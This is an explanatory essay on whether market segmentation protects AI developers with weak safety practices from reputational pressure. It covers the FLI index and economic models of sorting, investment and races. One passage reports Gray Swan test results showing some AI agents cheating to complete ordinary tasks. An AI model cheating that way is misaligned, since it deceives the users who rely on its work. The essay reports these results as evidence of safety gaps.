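# Market segmentation and reputational pressure on AI developers with weak safety practices

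## What the claim says and which companies it concerns

A small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some laws now bind these developers, but much of their work to prevent serious harm is still largely voluntary, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or training it to refuse help with weapons. This work costs money and delays products, and reputation is a common explanation for why companies do it anyway. If customers, employees and investors prefer careful developers, a careless one stands to lose sales, staff or funding, and a developer that foresees this loss will take more care. The expected loss is called reputational pressure.

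The opposing claim is that market segmentation shields developers with weak safety practices from reputational pressure. Different developers deal with different people, and those with the weakest practices may deal mostly with people who do not care about safety. The claim concerns three kinds of company: those that publish their models for anyone to download, Chinese laboratories, and firms that sell mainly to consumers. If the claim is right, bad press and poor rankings have the most effect on companies whose safety practices are already stronger.

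### The race to the top

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has relied on the reputational mechanism more than any of its rivals. *Making AI systems you can rely on*, its statement of purpose and values, includes the instruction "Ignite a race to the top on safety". When it published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) defined a race to the top more fully, as one in which developers are "incentivized to improve, rather than weaken, their models' safeguards". The policy is a safety framework, a developer's published account of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic issued the first version in September 2023 and hoped that rivals would introduce similar policies, which might in time become industry standards or feed into law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described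 the strategy as showing that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that safety becomes "something on which AI companies compete".

The channel that Amodei (2026) describes best is hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he reports, the other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He claims only that something similar happens "sometimes" with customers and the media. This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, and nobody has counted the cases. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, adds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a motive to praise its practices,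 so a rival may get a false impression of how much recruits care. Segmentation also limits this channel, because the messages go only to companies that made the candidate an offer, and a company that recruits from a different pool receives none.

Investors, like recruits, could put pressure on a careless developer, in their case by charging it more for capital or refusing to supply it. The more common worry is that they encourage carelessness instead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) describes a handful of firms racing for market share and investors' cash, calls the arrangement a recipe for the worst outcomes, and wants regulation to change the incentives. Amodei agrees in part, writing that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom.

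Amodei overstated the progress of the race to the top when he said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months of Anthropic's first policy. Meta took about 17 months. Anthropic's own later assessment is narrower and names only OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Both were already among the better-rated companies, so their response provides little evidence about the companies in dispute. Companies can also imitate weaker commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced parts of its policy with less binding goals, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, warned in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that others might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

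Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, accepts that competition can make some developers safer but denies that this is enough. He calls the separate task of getting every relevant developer to adopt safe enough practices the adoption problem. A single developer with weak safeguards can be enough to enable some harms. If eight developers block requests for help with a biological weapon and a ninth, equally capable, does not, the person who wants the help will use the ninth. A better industry average would not by itself reduce that person's chances of getting help, so reputational pressure has to be judged by its effect on the developers with the weakest safety practices.

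### The Future of Life Institute's index

Organisations that publicly compare developers often rely on reputational pressure. In late 2026, the testing company Gray Swan launched a public record of how models behave on safety tests. Its chief scientist, Zico Kolter, hoped it would spark a "race to the top", according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index's two-page summary gives its purpose as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards", to counterbalance competition that may reward profit over safety.

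The index is also the most convenient way to identify the companies the claim concerns. For the Summer 2026 edition, FLI's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains, using public documents and a 35-question survey of the companies. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains that matched their expertise, applying an absolute standard and choosing their own weights. FLI averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores into an overall score on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

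| Developer | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for Current Harms | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | C- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

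Here, a high-rated developer is one with an overall grade of C or better, and a low-rated developer is one with a grade below C. This cutoff is sensible because it falls in the widest gap between any two neighbours in the table, the 0.69 points between Google DeepMind and Meta, though it can look arbitrary because Google DeepMind clears it by only 0.01. Smaller differences, such as the 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, mean little.

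The scores are expert judgements, and outsiders cannot see how far the experts disagreed because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) keeps individual grades confidential. The larger problem is that FLI, as it concedes, struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice because companies control what they publish. A company that tests its models thoroughly but publishes nothing will score badly. One of the six domains, Information Sharing, grades openness directly. Its ten indicators include whether the company answered FLI's own survey and whether it endorsed a statement FLI organised in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

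This has little effect on the divide between the top three companies and the other six. If reviewers weighted those ten indicators equally, the survey and the statement together could shift an overall score by at most 0.14. Averaging the published letter grades in the five domains other than Information Sharing still puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind clearly above the rest. But disclosure accounts for some of the gap between the leaders and the two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. In Current Harms, which relies on benchmark tests of the models and so depends less on what a company chooses to publish, those two score only a third of a grade below OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and well above Meta.

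FLI also has its own position on AI safety. Its chair, the physicist Max Tegmark, told the journalist Nihal Krishan that only "binding safety standards on everyone" can ultimately work (Krishan, 2026, *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*). FLI gives Existential Safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, the same weight as any other domain. All six low-rated developers received an F in it. A company that thinks such risks are remote can reply that FLI is marking it down for disagreeing. Mistral is the clearest case, since FLI says its leadership consistently downplays frontier risk and sometimes dismisses it.

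Other low-rated developers could object on different grounds. A Chinese company can point out that it answers to a regulator and has had less reason to write a voluntary framework for the public. FLI gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese law to reduce this bias, but still marked down Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud for having no published framework. A company that publishes its models can object to the indicator on protecting safeguards from fine-tuning (further training, which can remove a model's refusals), because nobody can enforce that protection on a copy running on someone else's machine. A supporter of the index would answer that this lack of control is the risk, which seems right, but it also means that the grade partly measures a company's business model.

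Gray Swan's results partly support FLI's ordering. iAfrica reports that, on a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, while open-weight models from Z.ai, Nvidia and the Chinese developer Moonshot were among the worst. Google DeepMind's results fit the ordering less well. Its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, more than xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%, yet Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives 8.0% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. A single grade per developer hides differences that large between models. FLI's index also leaves out Nvidia and Moonshot, so the six low-rated developers are only some of the companies the claim could cover.

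### Three groups and some awkward members

A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called its parameters or weights. A closed developer keeps the file on its own servers and sells access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run or alter it without the developer's involvement. Many users of open-weight models instead buy access from a host, a separate company that runs the model.

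This arrangement could blunt reputational pressure because when a customer leaves in disgust, the host loses a sale but the developer may lose nothing. However, Kolter argues that anyone deploying an open-weight model on their own machines wants to know that it has "reasonable alignment built in", meaning that it behaves as intended by default. If he is right, hosts might pass some pressure back to developers by choosing which models to carry. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral all belong to the open-weight group. So does Meta, which became known in AI for its downloadable Llama models, although Krishan now counts it among the closed developers.

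Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also make up the Chinese group. The argument is that their domestic customers, staff and investors look to the state to set safety rules and pay little attention to a Western nonprofit's rankings. FLI's findings lend this some support, since FLI attributes the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely to the Chinese regulatory environment. The findings do not show that anyone in China is indifferent to safety, because a buyer who trusts the regulator may still care about it a good deal.

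The consumer-focused group includes Meta, which offers its assistant inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot and is now part of SpaceX. The argument is that people who use a free assistant inside an app they already have are unlikely to study its maker's safety framework first. Both companies fit more than one category. Meta also has a history of open-weight releases, and xAI, which Krishan classes as closed, has published the weights of some older Grok models.

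OpenAI fits the claim worst. It became famous through ChatGPT, a consumer product, yet it has the second-highest score in the index. Selling to consumers therefore cannot by itself free a developer from pressure, unless OpenAI's business customers, employees or investors supply the pressure that its consumers do not. Mistral fits poorly for the opposite reason. It seeks business from European companies and governments, which one would expect to examine safety practices closely, yet it came last.

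The groups do not explain the ranking neatly. Krishan observes that the top four are American companies with closed models, but that xAI, also American and closed, scores close to DeepSeek, which is Chinese and open. Tegmark declined to speculate on whether the leaders do well because they are American or because they are the richest and longest established. Nine companies are too few to separate the effects of nationality, wealth, age and openness, and a correlation between any of these and a low grade would not show that customers' indifference caused it.

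### What buyers mean by safety

Anthropic says on its values page that building "reliable, trustworthy, and secure systems" is a collective responsibility and that "the market agrees". This is probably true, since a bank that buys an AI model wants correct answers and privacy for its clients' data, and it will leave a supplier that fails on either count. Procurement departments usually mean these two things by "safety".

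Catastrophic-risk safety, by contrast, means measures against mass-casualty misuse of a model or loss of human control over it. The bank gains almost nothing from a filter that stops a stranger from using the same model to design a pathogen. The harm from a failed filter falls mainly on people who never bought the product, and a filter that is too strict may block some questions from the bank's own chemists. A customer can therefore care intensely about ordinary safety and still put no pressure on developers to address the risks that worry FLI.

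Problems that bother customers and larger safety risks can overlap. Customers dislike an agent that cheats on its tasks, and Gray Swan classifies the same behaviour under loss of control, so a developer that fixes the cheating to please customers may also reduce a larger risk. The overlap is weakest for biological and chemical misuse, where the paying customer rarely sees the failure. FLI's index combines both kinds of problem in one overall grade, which covers user privacy as well as existential safety. Buyers who avoid a low-rated developer may therefore be worried about data protection and never have thought about pathogens.

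### Four conditions

The strong form of the claim is that low-rated developers are never punished for poor catastrophic-risk safety. This can be true only if four conditions all hold. A weaker version, that these developers are punished only slightly, could still be true if some of the conditions held only approximately.

1. **The people a low-rated developer deals with do not value safety.** This covers workers and funders as well as customers, and indifference among one of these groups does not establish it among the rest. What people do counts for more here than what they say, since a preference that never alters a purchase or a job decision costs the developer nothing.

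2. **Those who do value safety have left or never came.** Sorting is the process by which such people leave a low-rated developer and indifferent people take their place. The condition needs separate evidence, because a company whose customers are mostly indifferent may still depend on a few who are not: one large corporate account, say, or a research team that could resign together. Even "never came" is less comfortable for the developer than it sounds. A company that wants to grow needs people it does not yet have, and their absence is a cost.

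3. **Damage does not spread from other firms.** A spillover occurs when one company's conduct harms another's reputation. If an accident at one laboratory made the public distrust all AI products, a developer could lose customers who had never thought about its own safety record. Spillovers can also fall on the careful, which would weaken their reason to take care.

4. **Nothing other than reputation reaches the firm.** Governments can act whether or not customers care. Anthropic points to California, New York and the European Union, which have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and the Future of Life Institute observed that Meta and xAI were among the companies that issued fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. If this condition alone fails, segmentation may still block reputational pressure, but it no longer follows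 that low-rated developers can ignore safety.

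## Economic models of when reputational pressure reaches a firm

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) write that a company with a better reputation for safety "will probably find it easier to attract the best talent and the most customers". This could be true of most companies but false of a particular one. Economic models help distinguish these cases because building one requires stating what a company's customers, workers and investors must be like for their opinion of the company to change its behaviour. The models can identify which facts about AI buyers would matter, but not what those buyers want.

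### A threshold for changing course

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to adopt a safety practice that costs C a year, such as testing every model for dangerous abilities before release. It has revenue R, and a share f of that revenue comes from buyers who care about safety. If the developer refuses to adopt the practice, a fraction s of those buyers will go elsewhere. Each dollar of lost revenue costs the developer only its profit margin m, because it no longer pays to serve the customers who left. A developer interested only in profit therefore adopts the practice when

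f × s × m × R > C

In an invented example, two developers each have revenue of $1,000 million and a margin of 0.5. The practice costs $40 million, and the share of concerned buyers who would leave without it, s, is 0.3. A developer that gets 70% of its revenue from concerned buyers stands to lose 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 × $1,000 million = $105 million, so it adopts the practice. A developer that gets 10% of its revenue from them stands to lose $15 million, so it does not. The loss equals the cost when f, the share of revenue from concerned buyers, is 40/150, or about 0.27. Estimating the real values of f and s would take surveys and experiments.

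This is the segmentation claim in its simplest form. Both developers face the same press and rankings, but only one responds. Under the formula, a developer with mostly indifferent customers could still feel pressure if the practice were less expensive. At a cost of 10, the threshold falls to about 0.07, and both developers adopt. One would therefore expect a low-rated developer to publish a policy document well before it agrees to delay a product. The concentration of revenue among concerned buyers also matters. If the 10% of revenue from these buyers comes from a single corporate account that is certain to leave, s is 1, the expected loss is 50, and the developer adopts the practice.

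The prospect of more revenue has a similar effect. Suppose the developer with f = 0.1 hopes to win another 300 of revenue, mostly from banks and hospitals. If 70% of that revenue would come from concerned buyers, and 30% of those buyers would refuse a supplier without the practice, the developer has a further 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 300 = 31.5 at stake. This raises the total at stake to 46.5, which is enough to change its decision.

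When hosts pay an open-weight developer nothing, R does not fall if a customer leaves a host. The left-hand side of the formula would then be close to zero even if every user cared about safety.

Sorting protects a careless developer only if something stops it from winning back the customers it lost. Suppose the developer with f = 0.7 refuses the practice and loses its 105. Its remaining customers would not leave over safety, but if the lost customers would return once it adopted the practice, adoption is still worth 105 a year to it, as before. They might not return if they have signed long contracts, if they no longer believe the developer's promises, or if a rival already serves them and is ready to cut its price to keep them.

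### Why a firm may choose to be the unsafe one

Avner Shaked and John Sutton analysed that last possibility in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (1982). They showed that two firms may deliberately offer different levels of quality, even though all buyers prefer the better product, because firms that sell identical products have to compete on price. Their argument works for any kind of quality that buyers value to different degrees. The simplified version below applies it to safety.

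Two firms sell products that are identical except that each may be safe or unsafe. Providing safety and serving customers both cost nothing. Every buyer buys one product. Buyers differ in their taste for safety, t, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A buyer with taste t will pay up to t × S extra for the safe product, so S is the most that anyone would pay for safety. The firms choose whether to be safe, observe each other's choice, and then set prices.

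Suppose only one firm is safe, and it charges p while the unsafe firm charges q. A buyer chooses the safe product if t × S is more than the price difference, p − q. The buyer with t = (p − q)/S is therefore indifferent, and buyers with a lower t choose the unsafe product.

- The unsafe firm earns q × (p − q)/S, which is highest when q = p/2.
- The safe firm earns p × (1 − (p − q)/S), which is highest when p = (S + q)/2.

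Both conditions hold only when p = 2S/3 and q = S/3. The dividing line then falls at t = 1/3. The safe firm sells to two thirds of buyers and earns 4S/9, while the unsafe firm sells to the remaining third and earns S/9.

If both firms are safe, buyers choose between them only on price. Each firm gains by undercutting the other until the price reaches cost, which is zero, so neither earns anything. The same happens if both are unsafe. With S = 9, the results are as follows.

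| Choices | Prices | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| One safe, one unsafe | 6 (safe), 3 (unsafe) | 4 (safe), 1 (unsafe) |
| Both safe | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Both unsafe | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The unsafe firm could become safe for free, but it would then lose its entire profit of 1. Buyers do punish it, in the sense that it earns 3 less than the safe firm. The punishment gives it no reason to change, however, because its rival already holds the more profitable position. A finding that careless firms earn less than careful ones would therefore not show that reputational pressure is making anyone more careful.

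The unsafe firm's profit rises when customers value safety more. If S doubles to 18, the safe firm's price becomes 12 and the unsafe firm's becomes 6, with profits of 8 and 2. The safe firm charges more to the customers who care most about safety, which lets the unsafe firm raise its own price without losing customers. On these assumptions, a campaign that made worried people more worried could increase the profits of the company it targeted.

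The result is different if the campaign reaches people who were indifferent. Doubling S leaves the buyer with t = 0 as unconcerned as before. If instead everyone's taste rises by the same amount, so that t runs from 0.5 to 1.5, and S stays at 9, the same calculation gives prices of 7.5 and 1.5. The unsafe firm's share of buyers falls from a third to a sixth, and its profit falls from 1 to 0.25. If tastes run from 1 to 2, its profit falls to zero. So an unsafe firm's profit depends less on buyers' average concern than on whether some buyers still have almost none.

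### What the differentiation result depends on

The result depends most on the assumption that the products differ only in safety. AI models also differ in ability, speed and language, and buyers care about all of these. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) applies the idea of quality differences to AI models but ranks them by capability, with no term for safety. In its formula, a model's market share rises with its capability, falls with its price, and also depends on users' unpredictable individual preferences. Under one setting of the formula, a model twice as capable as its only rival, at the same price, wins two thirds of the users and the rival keeps the rest.

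If developers' products also differ in ways other than safety, two equally safe developers would not compete each other's profits down to zero. A low-rated developer would therefore not need to be less safe than its rival to avoid a price war. If it could earn more from those other differences than from being the cheaper, less safe option, it would gain by catching up on safety. This seems a serious objection to applying Shaked and Sutton's result directly to AI developers, most of which offer more than a lower price.

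The number of unsafe firms also matters. A single unsafe firm can make a profit, but two or more will undercut each other until their price falls to zero. With S = 9, the safe firm charges 4.5, sells to half the buyers and earns 2.25, while the unsafe firms earn nothing. The case with several unsafe firms looks closer to the situation of the six developers that fall below C in the Future of Life Institute's index, since several of them publish models that any host can run. An unsafe firm in that position would gain nothing by matching the safe firm, because that would start a price war between them. It could gain by choosing an intermediate level of safety, which would separate it from both the safe firm and its unsafe rivals.

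The model also assumes that everyone buys, in which case the less safe firm does best by offering no safety at all. If buyers can instead decline to buy, and a product with no safety is worthless to them, that firm does best by offering four sevenths of its rival's level of safety. It would never catch up with the leader, but it would improve whenever the leader does, in a kind of race to the top.

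The same logic applies to the unsafe firm's customers when safety is expensive. If it costs 3 to serve each buyer safely, the prices rise to 8 and 4, and the unsafe firm's profit rises from 1 to about 1.8. The unsafe firm prefers to be unsafe even when safety costs nothing, which is the assumption least favourable to carelessness.

Two further assumptions concern the buyers. The first is that they can tell which product is safe. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models how they might learn this. In the model, media outlets can pay to investigate developers and then advise users whether to adopt their products. Outlets that do not investigate give random advice. If users have only random advice, a careless developer loses no more customers than a careful one, however much those customers care about safety. In the threshold formula, f can therefore be high while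 s is close to zero.

Buyers must also want the kind of safety at issue. In the differentiation model, a buyer pays extra for something she enjoys herself. Catastrophic-risk safety mostly protects other people, so a buyer would pay for it only out of concern for them or a dislike of being associated with the harm. Plausibly, many more buyers place little or no value on this kind of safety than on accuracy or privacy. That would favour the segmentation claim, but it is a guess about tastes, and the model provides no way to check it.

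### Sorting among workers

Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak made a similar argument about staff in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005). Some workers care about their employer's mission and will work hard without large bonuses if they share it. Employers and workers therefore both gain when they are matched by mission. Competition for staff encourages this matching and does not push employers towards a single mission. Besley and Ghatak had organisations such as schools and charities in mind, but AI laboratories also employ many people who say they joined for a cause.

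Researchers may also choose an employer for a cause other than safety. A researcher who worries about catastrophe may prefer a high-rated developer, while one who believes that anyone should be able to download powerful models for free may prefer an open-weight developer and work just as hard there. Under this kind of sorting, a low-rated developer hires people with different priorities rather than people nobody else wanted, and it may not notice that researchers who prefer high-rated developers never applied.

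How much this protects the developer depends on how many such people exist. Suppose it needs 100 specialists, but only 80 suitable ones are indifferent to its safety record. The other 20 would each want an extra $50,000 a year to join. If the developer can pay only those 20 more, its reputation costs it $1 million a year. If it has to pay everyone the same, the cost is $5 million. If 100 suitable specialists were indifferent, the cost would be zero. The cost depends on the attitude of the last person the developer needs to hire, so a small shortage of indifferent specialists can be expensive even when most are indifferent.

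A matched workforce also means that the researchers who would have objected to a hasty release work elsewhere, so no one at the developer objects. This effect costs the developer nothing and may matter more.

### Investors, and the choice between exit and voice

Investors can also refuse to deal with a careless company. In *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (2001), Robert Heinkel, Alan Kraus and Josef Zechner modelled what happens when "green" investors will not hold shares in polluting firms and other investors have to hold them instead. If a fifth of investors refuse, each of the others must on average hold 25% more than before, and if half refuse, twice as much. Holding more of the same shares is riskier, so they pay less for them. A polluting firm then raises less money from each share it sells, and it cleans up if the lower share price costs it more than cleaning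 up would.

Heinkel and colleagues found, using values they considered realistic, that green investors had to control more than 20% of funds before any polluting firm would reform. They put the actual share at no more than 10%. The 20% figure describes polluting companies a generation ago and is not an estimate for AI. More generally, investors, like customers, may have no effect until enough of them act. The mechanism also requires a company that sells shares. A developer funded by its parent company's profits or a rich founder could ignore a lower share price for a long time, although staff who are paid in shares might not.

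A higher cost of capital may even make matters worse. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (2022), Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue found that polluting companies polluted more when raising money became more expensive, while clean companies changed little when it became cheaper. They argue that expensive capital makes a company favour projects that pay off soon, which for a polluter tend to be its existing dirty operations. For example, a cleaner plant that costs $40 million today and brings in $60 million in five years is worth building if the company's cost of capital is 5% a year, because the $60 million is worth $47 million today. At 12% it is worth only $34 million, so the company keeps the old plant.

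An AI developer short of money might likewise cut research whose benefits are years away and release its current model sooner. The effect on its overall danger is less clear than with pollution, because training a more capable model is also expensive and takes time to bring a return. A developer that cannot afford to train one poses less risk of some kinds.

Refusing to invest is an example of what the economist Albert Hirschman called exit. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he contrasted leaving an organisation with voice, which means staying and pressing it to change. He noticed that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave and would have complained the loudest. An organisation can therefore lose its best critics without losing enough customers to make it reconsider.

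Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared the two strategies formally in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). They concluded that voting achieves the best outcome for society if most investors care even slightly about social harm, whereas exit does not unless everyone cares a good deal. An example shows why slight concern is enough. A shareholder owns one hundred-thousandth of a company that is voting on a safety measure, which would cost the company $40 million and prevent $100 million of harm to strangers. Her share of the cost is $400. If she values preventing each dollar of harm at only a thousandth of a cent, the measure is worth $1,000 to her, and she votes for it. Selling her shares would achieve much less, because someone who does not care about the harm would buy them at a small discount.

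The finding reverses when most investors are purely selfish. They outvote the rest, and exit becomes more effective than voice, though neither usually achieves the best outcome. If concerned investors sell their shares in a low-rated developer, they help to create the selfish majority that makes voting useless. If they stay, they may still be outvoted, either because they are already a minority or because a founder holds most of the votes. Workers have no vote in most companies, so their voice usually depends on a credible threat to leave. That threat is strongest when many of them care, would act together, and have not yet left.

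### Shared industry reputation

All of these models assume that people can tell one firm from another. Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett considered the opposite case in *Strategic Responses to the Reputation Commons Problem* (2002). When outsiders can't distinguish careful firms from careless ones, they judge the whole industry by its worst accident. The industry's reputation then resembles a commons, a shared resource that every firm benefits from but has too little reason to protect.

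Suppose nine AI developers of equal size share a reputation, and an accident at one of them would cost the industry 900 in lost sales, or 100 per firm. If that firm considers only its own sales, it has no reason to spend 200 to prevent the accident, even though the other eight would lose 800 between them. Shared reputation therefore contradicts one part of the segmentation claim, because a developer with indifferent customers can still suffer from a rival's accident. But it gives that developer little reason to take more care itself, and mainly gives the other firms a reason to restrain it.

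It is also unclear how the damage would reach customers who do not care about safety. They might learn something from the accident that matters to them for other reasons, such as that an AI agent cannot be trusted with a bank account. Governments might also respond with rules that bind every developer. If neither happens, customers who ignored their own supplier's safety record will probably ignore another developer's. Studies of industries that have had accidents could test whether the damage spreads in this way.

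King and colleagues described two ways for firms to respond. They can protect their common reputation together, for example with an industry code, or they can help outsiders tell firms apart, as public ratings like the Future of Life Institute's do. The better such ratings work, the less a careful developer suffers from a careless one's accident, and the less reason it has to press the careless one to improve. Ratings and shared reputation are both supposed to discipline low-rated developers, but each weakens the other's effect.

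Rivals who want to restrain a careless firm have ways to do so that do not depend on customers. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies a race in which teams that skip precautions develop faster but may suffer a disaster that wipes out their gains. If careless teams are twice as fast and the chance of disaster is roughly 50% to 83%, everyone would do better if all were careful, but teams that copy their most successful rivals mostly end up careless.

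Han and colleagues then allowed careful teams to punish careless ones by slowing them down, for example by reporting misconduct to the authorities and the media or by refusing to collaborate, though this also slows the careful team. When the prize for winning is large and the punishment is severe enough to stop both teams, careful behavior can prevail across that whole range. Han and colleagues warn that punishment can also suppress useful innovation when the risk is low. A developer that needs nothing from its rivals could ignore a refusal to collaborate, but not a report to a regulator.

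### What models of AI development add

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, began from the standard view that markets reward safe products if companies and buyers have accurate information and buyers act on a preference for safety. They doubted that AI meets these conditions. Few buyers can assess a complex model, and those who wait to learn from accidents may learn too late if the accident is irreversible. Much of the harm would also fall on third parties, who cannot punish the developer by taking their business elsewhere.

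Their analysis of competition suggests that the segmentation claim, if true, could have consequences beyond the low-rated developers. A company takes care, in their model, when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

A developer assigns probability p to its rival taking care. Its payoff from taking care is a if the rival also takes care and b if the rival does not. Its payoffs from cutting corners in those two cases are c and d. Customers who punish carelessness reduce c and d, which makes care more attractive. But a developer that knows its rival's customers will not punish carelessness has to lower p. Depending on the payoffs, that may be enough to make it cut corners as well.

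*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a Toulouse School of Economics working paper, contains the most detailed model of this kind. Two identical firms each decide whether to release a product now or test it first and release it later. The product is unsafe with probability λ. A safe product earns its maker 1 per period if that firm is the only seller. An unsafe product costs its maker L, the part of the damage for which the firm is liable. If one firm releases early and the other follows, the early firm keeps a share k of the market, which is more than half.

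In the simplest case, tests always detect an unsafe product. A firm that releases alone without testing then expects a first-period profit of E = (1 − λ) − λL. When E is negative, the two firms would earn more between them by waiting. But each also gains from being first. This gain, G, is the probability that both products are safe, multiplied by k − 1/2 and by the weight the firms give to the second period. If G is larger than |E|, both firms rush, whatever each expects the other to do. If G is between half of |E| and |E|, each rushes only if it expects the other to, because two firms that release together share the early losses. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. If G is less than half of |E|, both wait.

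L in this model is legal liability, but losing customers after a disaster would affect a firm's decision in the same way. If λ is 0.3, k is 0.7, the chance that both products are safe is 0.6, and the second period matters as much as the first, then G is 0.12 and the outcome depends on L.

| Loss to the firm if its product is unsafe (L) | Expected first-period profit (E) | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
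| 2.5 | −0.05 | Rushes whatever its rival does |
| 3.0 | −0.20 | Rushes only if it expects its rival to |
| 3.5 | −0.35 | Waits whatever its rival does |

Choi and colleagues give both firms the same L, but segmentation would give them different ones. In the table, a developer with forgiving customers, at L = 2.5, always rushes. A rival with more demanding customers, at L = 3, would wait if the other firm did, but here it rushes too. Its customers' disapproval would be strong enough to hold it back only at L = 3.5. Moderate pressure on a high-rated developer may therefore fail because a low-rated one faces less. In the model, firms may also wait too long, each hoping the other will go first, when testing is poor and one firm's release would reveal whether the other's product is safe.

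Other race models explain weak safety practices without reference to customers. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. In one pattern of behaviour, called pacing, the leader eventually stops to let safety catch up, but a firm that is behind always races. People seem to behave similarly. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. A low-rated developer may therefore be careless because it is behind. If so, its practices should improve when it catches up, whereas a developer that is careless because its customers do not mind would have no such reason to change.

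*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) presents one of two models of reputational pressure that reaches developers unevenly. In it, an established company must meet a stricter safety standard than a newcomer to avoid damage to its reputation, because the public and regulators watch it more closely. Training an AI model to be safer makes it somewhat less useful in this set-up, so the newcomer can match the established company's performance with less data, and needs only a finite amount even when the established company has an unlimited supply. Uneven reputational pressure therefore helps the less scrutinised firm compete. This advantage shrinks quickly as the two standards converge. In one case based on language models, halving the gap between them multiplies the data the newcomer needs by nearly eight.

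*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines reputational pressure that reaches an AI provider through its business customers. A single provider supplies a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. When the model misbehaves, it damages the agencies' reputations but does not directly damage the provider's. The provider still has some reason to invest in safety, because a safer model is worth more to the agencies and the provider can charge them a higher fee. It may invest too little, since it captures only part of that extra value.

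How much the provider captures depends on its bargaining power. In Tsoy's formulas, a provider with no bargaining power makes no safety investment beyond the model's starting level, and the firms that use the model have to make their own. This resembles the position of an open-weight developer that collects no fee from hosts, although Tsoy doesn't analyze open-weight models and leaves them as a possible extension. The analysis also excludes catastrophic risks and covers only smaller failures, such as toxic language or bad advice.

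None of these models includes buyers who differ in how much they care about safety. In the Toulouse paper, the two firms divide the market without any consumer choosing between them on safety, and Tsoy's consumers all have the same tastes. Jagadeesan and colleagues vary the scrutiny each firm faces, and Askell and colleagues mention that buyers have different amounts of information, but neither of these is a difference in buyers' preferences.

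Some models of trust in AI come closer. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), some users always adopt an AI product, some never do, and others respond to how its developer behaved in the past. Those who always adopt behave like the indifferent customers in the segmentation claim, but they don't prefer the unsafe product, and it may harm them like anyone else. In *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), users can base their trust on how well regulators have performed. This fits the suggestion that Chinese customers look to the state, and it shows how people who ignore a developer's reputation could still support safe development. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators as a source of information, because users need some way to learn how developers and regulators behave.

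The closest match is *Pricing AI Model Accuracy* (2025), in which firms compete on price and on two kinds of error, false alarms and missed detections. Buyers differ in how much each error harms them and in which they consider worse. The model could in principle describe a market for safety filters, which can block a harmless question or let a dangerous one through. But in the model both errors harm the buyer, whereas if a filter failed to block a catastrophic misuse, nearly all the harm would fall on other people. A model of the segmentation claim would need buyers who differ in how much they would pay to protect those other people, and developers that compete for them on capability as well as price. Until someone builds one, the theoretical case depends on Shaked and Sutton's general result and on an assumption that a sizeable group of AI buyers would pay almost nothing for this kind of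 safety.

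## Surveys and choice experiments on whether buyers will pay for safety

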